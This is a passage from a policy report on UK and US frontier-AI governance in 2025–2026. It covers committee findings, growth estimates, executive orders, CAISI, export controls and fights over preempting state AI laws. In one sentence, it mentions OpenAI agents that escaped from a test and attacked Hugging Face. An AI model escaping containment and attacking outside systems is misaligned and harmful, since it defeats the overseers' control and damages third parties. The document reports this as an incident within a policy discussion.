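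### Two committees ask for more

Two parliamentary committees called for broader laws that autumn, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September after a year-long inquiry. The committee was mainly concerned with AI that people already encounter, such as facial recognition in public places, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline.

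The committee found that many laws might apply to these systems but that no single body coordinated them. It also found that developers could too easily pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their products, even though a small employer can do little about a flaw in a model it bought. It asked for an AI bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It saw no conflict with growth where AI could be used safely, and cited a witness who said that the only growth worth having is growth that protects human rights.

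While the committee was taking evidence, Narayan had given it the government's view that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He preferred to build expertise inside the state, act quickly when something went wrong and adapt rules through bodies such as the AI Growth Lab, a regulatory sandbox scheme. AI can change faster than a statute, but Parliament often writes broad duties into an act and leaves the technical details to a regulator, who can update them.

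The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, examined frontier models. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Members then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Labour MPs hold seven of its eleven seats, which means much of the pressure came from the government's own side.

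The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. The state has no legal power to obtain a model for testing.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what companies claim about safety.
4. Companies face too few controls on how they train and contain models, and on how they use them internally before release.
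5. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a developer publishes an open-weight model.
9. People whom AI harms lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

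The fourth gap is the period before release, when a developer may use its best system internally for months, including to build the next one. Most proposals for AI regulation apply only once a company releases a model, so they would not cover an accident during that time. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, had escaped from a test.

The October amendment would help with some of these gaps. It could introduce incident reporting and compulsory tests, at least where essential services are involved, but it does much less about internal use, whistleblowers or redress for ordinary people. The committee thought no single law would be enough, and proposed a combination of targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

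### The £400 billion

The committee opened its report with AI's potential economic benefits. The OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. The committee said this could mean up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

Both numbers seem to come from the top of the OECD's range. If £38 billion is 1.3% of national output, then output is about £2.92 trillion, roughly the current size of the British economy. An extra 1.3% of growth a year compounds to about 13.8% over ten years, or £403 billion. An extra 0.4% a year compounds to only 4.1%, or £119 billion.

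| Extra growth per year | Extra output in the first year | Extra output in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points (bottom of the range) | £12 billion | £119 billion |
| 0.85 points (midpoint) | £25 billion | £258 billion |
| 1.3 points (top of the range) | £38 billion | £403 billion |

"Up to £400 billion" is therefore accurate, but "£120 billion to £400 billion" would have been more informative. The calculation also treats productivity, which is output per hour of work, as if it were total output. If AI puts many people out of work and they don't find other jobs, total hours worked would fall, so productivity could rise by 1.3% a year while the economy grew by less. But the calculation also ignores ordinary economic growth, and including it would make all the figures somewhat larger.

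Clifford's own figure of £400 billion was for 2030. If he meant the economy would be that much larger by then, AI would have to add about 2.6 percentage points of growth a year for five years, twice the OECD's highest estimate. The two figures do not independently support each other.

Neither the OECD's range nor the committee's sum measures the effect of regulation, but both can be used to estimate roughly what a delay would cost. If a badly designed law delayed all the benefits of AI by a full year, output in the tenth year would be between £12 billion and £43 billion lower. That would be a large loss, but a law aimed at a few frontier developers would be unlikely to delay every business in the country that long.

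Distrust could also have an economic cost. At the July hearing another minister, Blair McDougall, described AI adoption in Britain as "quite widespread but quite shallow", partly because people were unsure how far they wanted to go with it. If the committee is right that safety rules would reassure people, those rules could move Britain towards the upper end of the range.

### An international agreement first

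Burnham answered Byrne's committee in person on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham quoted a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He added that public and private organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

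Burnham proposed four principles: humans should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts should verify how well developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good. The second and third match gaps the committee had found. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a British law.

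The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called on nations to unite urgently behind human control of AI. Britain wants to pursue this through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Burnham said that leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. Byrne asked whether the laboratories would accept the principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

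An international agreement would be better than a British law in many ways, because it would cover developers that Britain cannot reach and companies could not escape it by moving. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an agreement there, and the AI summits have so far produced non-binding declarations. If Britain will act only alongside the United States, the US government effectively decides when Britain can act.

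### Would a law cost Britain the newest models?

Six days after Burnham's appearance, Jonathan Reynolds argued on the BBC that Britain should not legislate alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He said Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He thought that proposing rules with no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

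British businesses want to buy finished models, while the institute wants to test unfinished ones. AI companies have different reasons to provide each kind of access.

Companies would lose revenue if they stopped selling finished models in Britain, though they might still delay some launches. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith takes this as evidence that regulatory friction already harms Britain, but the 7% arose without any British AI law. Even if the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected only four more releases in every hundred. Britain is a smaller market than the EU and might fare worse with the same law, but these figures do not suggest that companies would stop releasing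 models there.

The institute's early access is more fragile, since a company earns nothing directly by letting British officials examine an unreleased model. Officials are right to worry about losing this access. Yet the institute's worst loss of access came in 2026 from a decision in Washington, and Britain's lack of a frontier law did not prevent it. Reynolds could reply that the talks to restore access would have been harder if Britain had been threatening American companies with penalties. That may be true, but there is no way to test it.

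The government's own bill is also hard to reconcile with his argument. In October, ministers asked Parliament for powers to inspect and test foreign AI developers and to punish those that refuse. If such powers drive companies away, the amendment should worry Reynolds too. Afterwards, the institute was still reporting results on OpenAI's tools, two of which had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. This is limited evidence that companies will stay, because it covers only a few weeks and ministers have not yet used the powers.

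Reynolds overstated his case in saying that no single country could pass such a law. California has already passed one on frontier models, though it does not require independent tests before release. California also has more leverage than Britain because many of the companies are based there. But Britain could regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though it belongs to an American company and could move some work abroad if British rules became too strict.

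Reynolds could have made a better argument by pointing to open-weight models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself warns that Chinese developers increasingly release such models, which are hard to control once downloaded. If Britain required testing before release, the rule might bind the American companies that already cooperate, while a Chinese developer ignored it and British users downloaded its model anyway.

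Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right as a matter of law, and Parliament can also choose how demanding to make them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it, but the paper also sets out how to write a narrow, flexible bill on frontier safety. Britain could give enforcement to a separate body and leave the scientific work to the AI Security Institute.

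The access argument also applies to only some of the committee's ten gaps. A company might hesitate to release its newest model in a country that could delay it for months. It is much less likely to leave because Britain protects whistleblowers or defines unacceptable risks. Large developers already have to report critical safety incidents to California, so sending a similar report to the UK government would take little extra work.

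## The United States: federal policy under the second Trump administration

The Trump administration began removing federal rules on frontier AI about a year and a half before it cut British testers off from some American models in 2026. In between, it gained considerable influence over AI companies, mostly in the name of national security, but it rarely used that influence to make them prove their models were safe.

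### The order Trump repealed

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Most of Biden's order assigned tasks to agencies, and by July 2024 they had finished every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

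One part of Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require reports from companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order did not require models to pass those tests or companies to get approval, so a company could report alarming results and still release the model. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

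Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

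### What the Action Plan dropped and kept

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Several aim at deregulation. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was to revisit Biden-era investigations that might "unduly burden AI innovation".

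The plan also kept more safety work than the administration's speeches suggested. It called for research into understanding and controlling models, and for work on making them resist attack. It also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, and for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. But the think tank IFP notes that these are recommendations to agencies and have no legal force.

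Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, summarised in the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. One sped up data-centre construction, and another promoted AI exports. The third told agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. This placed a new condition on the behaviour of models sold to the federal government, while the administration was asking agencies to remove conditions.

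The plan promised American dominance and prosperity but, unlike Clifford's plan in Britain, did not quantify them. The best-known sum from this period is the $500 billion of investment pledged for Project Stargate, a private data-centre venture that Trump announced in January 2025.

### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick said that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards were already voluntary.

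CAISI's duties changed when Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look for foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025), Paulo Carvao of Harvard saw a move away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability". But the old institute was already testing for the risks Lutnick listed, among others. The Action Plan then gave CAISI seventeen tasks, by the count of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

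Congress did not increase CAISI's funding to match its tasks. It gave CAISI $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISI could employ about 43 technical staff if it spent nothing on computing or managers, which is fewer than half as many as the British institute has.

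IFP estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the plan. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027, a large increase, while asking Congress to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. At a House hearing in July 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more funding. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to make CAISI permanent in law, thought it would eventually need about $100 million.

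CAISI's access to models grew despite this. Its predecessor had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI renegotiated both to fit the new administration's priorities and on 5 May 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before release, but they are voluntary, like those in Britain.

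A month later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about these reports on 26 June and asked the administration to let CAISI publish wherever possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI's public reports had described security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so ending publication would also deprive American businesses of warnings that the administration wanted them to hear.

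### Rules for the government's own AI

Federal agencies use AI to process benefit claims, screen travellers and read medical scans, and the White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for how they use it. Its March 2024 memorandum, issued under Biden, required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, check it for discrimination, and stop using systems that did not meet these requirements.

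The April 2025 replacement merged those two groups into one category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems before using them, assess their effects, keep them under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The budget office dropped the specific duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out and deal with a human instead. Because the narrower rules still bind agencies, they are stricter than anything the federal government now asks of frontier developers.

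*From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a Brookings Institution study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), calls the Biden approach "governance-led adoption" and the Trump approach "adoption-led governance". Under Biden, an agency's legal and oversight staff could hold up a system until they were satisfied. Under Trump, Denford and colleagues expect those staff to help get systems into use and to stop only the ones with serious problems. Federal AI contracts rose from 961 in 2024 to 1,743 in 2026.

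Denford and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the Chief AI Officers Council, where agencies coordinate their use of AI. They found that 89% of its members under Trump came from government jobs, compared with 19% under Biden, and concluded that the council had moved from ideas to execution. This comparison is weak because they classified Biden's 17 members by the job they held before joining and Trump's nine by their current job, so some of the gap may come from the method. Their reading of the memoranda is more convincing.

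### Mythos and the June directives

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved extremely good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and federal agencies were unprepared. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve hurriedly summoned the heads of banks. IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later.

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. The company had refused terms that allowed "any lawful use" of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a federal court then blocked the designation, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) recounts. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other AI suppliers,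 including OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their systems on its classified networks.

Trump nearly signed an order on frontier models that month but postponed the ceremony because he worried the order could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. An early draft had asked for 90 days' access to new models. *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June asks for 30 days.

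The text of this order, number 14409, is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
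4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks or utilities can repair their software early.

Developers choose whether to take part, and the order rules out using this section to create a licence or permit for new models. The order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in charge and gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role.

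PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) finds the new review very similar to Biden's requirement. But Biden's order compelled companies to report results and did not let officials test models themselves, whereas Trump's lets officials test a model only if the company agrees. The new review could therefore reveal more about companies that cooperate, but nothing about those that don't.

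On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum that had relied more on civilian bodies such as NIST for testing. The new memorandum requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant limited waivers.

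That clause makes sense to a commander who does not want a supplier switching off software during a battle. It also means that a company that discovers its model is dangerous cannot withdraw it from military use without the government's consent, even if the company has committed to stop using models that fail a safety test.

The most forceful federal intervention of the year came a week later, on 12 June, when Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls now covered its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

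The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group sceptical of AI controls, argues that the Commerce Department did what Trump's order had promised not to do. This is not strictly true, because the order said only that its own section did not create a licensing power, and Lutnick used an older export law. But the criticism is right in practice, because for 18 days the government kept a finished American product from everyone who wanted to buy it, which the Biden order had never done.

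### A private rulebook and a public accord

The voluntary framework took shape on 4 August, when AI companies met officials at the White House. The government did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026).

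On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, publicly signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for companies to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and for an internal team to check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should also check the monitoring, and independent board members should oversee all of it.

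Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Outside audits would be an improvement if companies carried them out honestly. But the accord mainly specifies who checks the controls. None of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to define that level for themselves.

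The signatories interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility". The accord does state that laws might eventually make sense.

On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in under two years. Its stated job is still to arrange voluntary tests and standards with industry.

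On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out.

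*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force is supposed to put the accord into practice, and that Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such a body for stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers and expel them from the business because federal law makes them join. Without a similar law for AI, a company expelled from its self-regulatory organisation could keep operating.

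### Hoax, guardrails and subpoenas

Trump's statements changed several times that autumn. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

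These remarks conflict less than they seem to, because someone can accept voluntary guardrails and still oppose regulation. The accord is consistent with both positions. The September remark is the hardest to reconcile with the others, since Trump signed a safety accord 15 days later. None of the three statements changed developers' federal duties.

Meanwhile, the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify*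 (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and force changes to its models.

The FTC can already act against AI developers that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, without a new AI law. Advertising a model as safe while knowing otherwise may count as deception. But this power depends on what a company has told its customers, so it is weaker against a developer that promises little. It also does little about a dangerous model that has not yet reached customers.

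### Which changes created or removed a duty

| Date | Action | Effect on legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Ended large developers' duty to report on training and tests |
| April 2025 | New budget office rules | Narrowed agencies' duties when they use AI |
| June 2025 | Safety institute becomes CAISI | None for companies |
| July 2025 | Action Plan and three orders | None from the plan; one order added a neutrality condition for federal suppliers |
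| 2 June 2026 | Order 14409 | Agencies must set up a review; developers may ignore it |
| 5 June 2026 | Memorandum 11 | New contract terms for national security suppliers |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls | Barred foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | None |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | None so far |
| October 2026 | FTC demands | Companies must supply evidence |

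The administration removed the only general federal duty to report a frontier model's dangers to the government. The duties it added serve other purposes, such as restricting foreign access to models or ensuring that the military can keep using them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the June directives. "Custodial" is more accurate than "cautious" because the government took more control of AI without requiring developers to be more careful.

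### The administration's case and its critics

The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it refused to burden the industry, and that China will take the lead if that changes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's policies "overreaching and harmful" and warns of the cost of complying with many different state laws.

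In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu briefly had the top-rated open-weight model, and it won business customers with low prices. If the U.S. government delays an American model for months, some of those customers will download a Chinese one that the government hasn't tested. Chinese competition is therefore a good argument against long reviews before release, but a poor one against Biden's reporting duty, which did not delay releases and applied only to companies that could afford to train very large models.

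The administration's argument against writing rules early is stronger. According to the figures Kaplan disclosed, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Biden's order would have missed them unless officials had lowered its threshold. The NSA can instead judge a model by its capabilities, but the June order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

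The review's critics include the coalition that wrote to Trump in September, which wants oversight that the public can see, and the Internet Governance Project, which wants less government control. The Project reports complaints that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because the government had already shown with Anthropic that it would retaliate and because business customers might refuse any model that had not passed. A company that fails has no published standard to consult and no right of appeal.

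Both groups object to the secrecy, and they are mostly right. The NSA has good reason to hide its exact tests, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn which weaknesses to look for. These risks do not justify hiding who must be told about a failed test, how long a review can last or how the government picks the partners who get a model first.

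## The United States: the attempt to override state AI laws

After Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty, most binding safety rules for American frontier developers were state laws. His administration wanted to override many of them. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to do so, but Colorado had weakened its own AI law under pressure.

### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so when a federal statute conflicts with a state one, judges apply the federal statute. Congress can list the state laws it wants to override, or a court can find a conflict that Congress never mentioned, such as when a company cannot obey both laws at once. A federal agency can also override state law through regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority.

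An executive order binds only federal agencies, so it cannot override a state's law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But a president can still make a state law expensive to keep by suing the state or withholding federal money.

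Congress has preempted state laws many times. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that major preemption laws have typically had bipartisan support and that Congress rarely takes over an entire policy area. Differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption; the industry also had to serve a national market in which economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. AI developers fit that description, since they sell the same model across states. It is less clear that state AI laws differ enough to cause much trouble.

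### What the contested laws require

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires developers to produce safety plans and incident reports, and to publish a report on the uses, limits and risks of each new frontier model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the law as light-touch by design and mostly approves. But he points out that a company can comply with a document that contains almost nothing, and gives xAI's short, general safety plan as an example.

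New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the fines and brought the text close to California's law. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 and added a requirement for independent audits.

The table compares these laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, using details from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

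| Law or draft | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | $1 million per violation per day |

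Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. Developers of these systems and the organisations using them had to disclose information about them and try to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The act also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It could affect a small company that sells software for sorting job applications, even though such a company would be far below SB 53's threshold.

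### The cost of fifty rulebooks

Trump made the growth case for preemption in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The order contains no estimate of compliance costs or of how many start-ups they have hurt.

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, lists an essay he co-wrote in 2025 under the title "1,000 AI Bills". Most bills never become law, and those that do may be nearly identical. If it cost a start-up $40,000 to understand and comply with one state's AI law, fifty unrelated laws would cost it $2 million, but fifty copies of the same law would cost little more than $40,000. The compliance burden depends largely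 on how much the laws differ, which a count of bills doesn't measure.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois differ very little. Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical". A developer could write one safety plan for all three states and report every incident by the earliest deadline that applies. The laws place little burden on start-ups because the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

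California's AB 2013 is a better example for supporters of overriding state laws. It requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. Colorado's original act also demanded a lot of paperwork from ordinary businesses. The cost argument is therefore strongest against laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

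Trump also credited his deregulation with "trillions of dollars of investments". If that is true, investors committed the money while states were proposing hundreds of AI laws, so the prospect of state regulation cannot have deterred them much. But most of the contested laws had not yet taken effect, and incompatible audit rules in twenty states could cause real problems.

### Two defeats in Congress

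In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models and automated decisions, while letting them keep laws that made AI easier to use. Congress would have put almost nothing in place of the blocked laws. Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

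The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, blames the moratorium's defeat on poor drafting and procedural problems. Ted Cruz, the senator behind the moratorium, had to fit it to the special rules for budget bills, and his team's vague wording covered more than they had publicly claimed. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Opposition to preemption was still weaker than the vote suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he had lost.

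Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. The attempt failed in December 2025, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it (Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*).

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, days after Scalise gave up. It gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

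1. The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
3. States on the list would lose access to some leftover money from a federal broadband programme, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission and the FTC had to examine whether federal rules on disclosure and deception could override state laws.

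These tools are weaker than they sound. The task force can sue, but it has to persuade a judge. The order lets agencies attach only the conditions that federal law allows. Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would spare state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and government purchasing. These exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the order still lets the task force sue over a state child safety law, though the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers.

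In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative framework and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A court could also disagree with the FTC's reading, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

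States continued to regulate AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reports that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, responded to Trump's threat by calling the state "pretty independent."

The same story correctly reported no indication that the White House had withheld money under the order. It also reported no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law, but the Justice Department had already joined a lawsuit against Colorado.

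### Colorado rewrites its law

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, about twelve weeks before the AI Act was due to take effect. It argued that the act violated its freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, using only the equal protection argument.

The dispute is about disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another. For example, hiring software that marks down applicants with career gaps will reject more women than men, even if nobody intended it. Colorado's act required companies to guard against such effects. The Justice Department said this forced companies to discriminate by race and sex, and also objected that the act permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

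The strength of this argument depends on how companies would comply. A developer that raised every woman's score would be treating people differently because of their sex, but one that stopped penalising career gaps for everyone would not. The government's lawyers also argued that the act threatened national and economic security, but the case did not depend on preemption or on showing that the act was expensive.

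No judge ruled on the legal challenge to Colorado's AI act. Colorado's attorney general, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge then paused enforcement until the court decided on xAI's forthcoming request to block the act.

Colorado's legislature replaced the act before that happened, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months later than the old one would have. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new version drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes and limits developers' liability to the uses they intended, marketed or agreed to. It mostly requires companies to give people notice and certain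 rights. For the first three years, a company gets 60 days to fix an alleged violation before the state can act.

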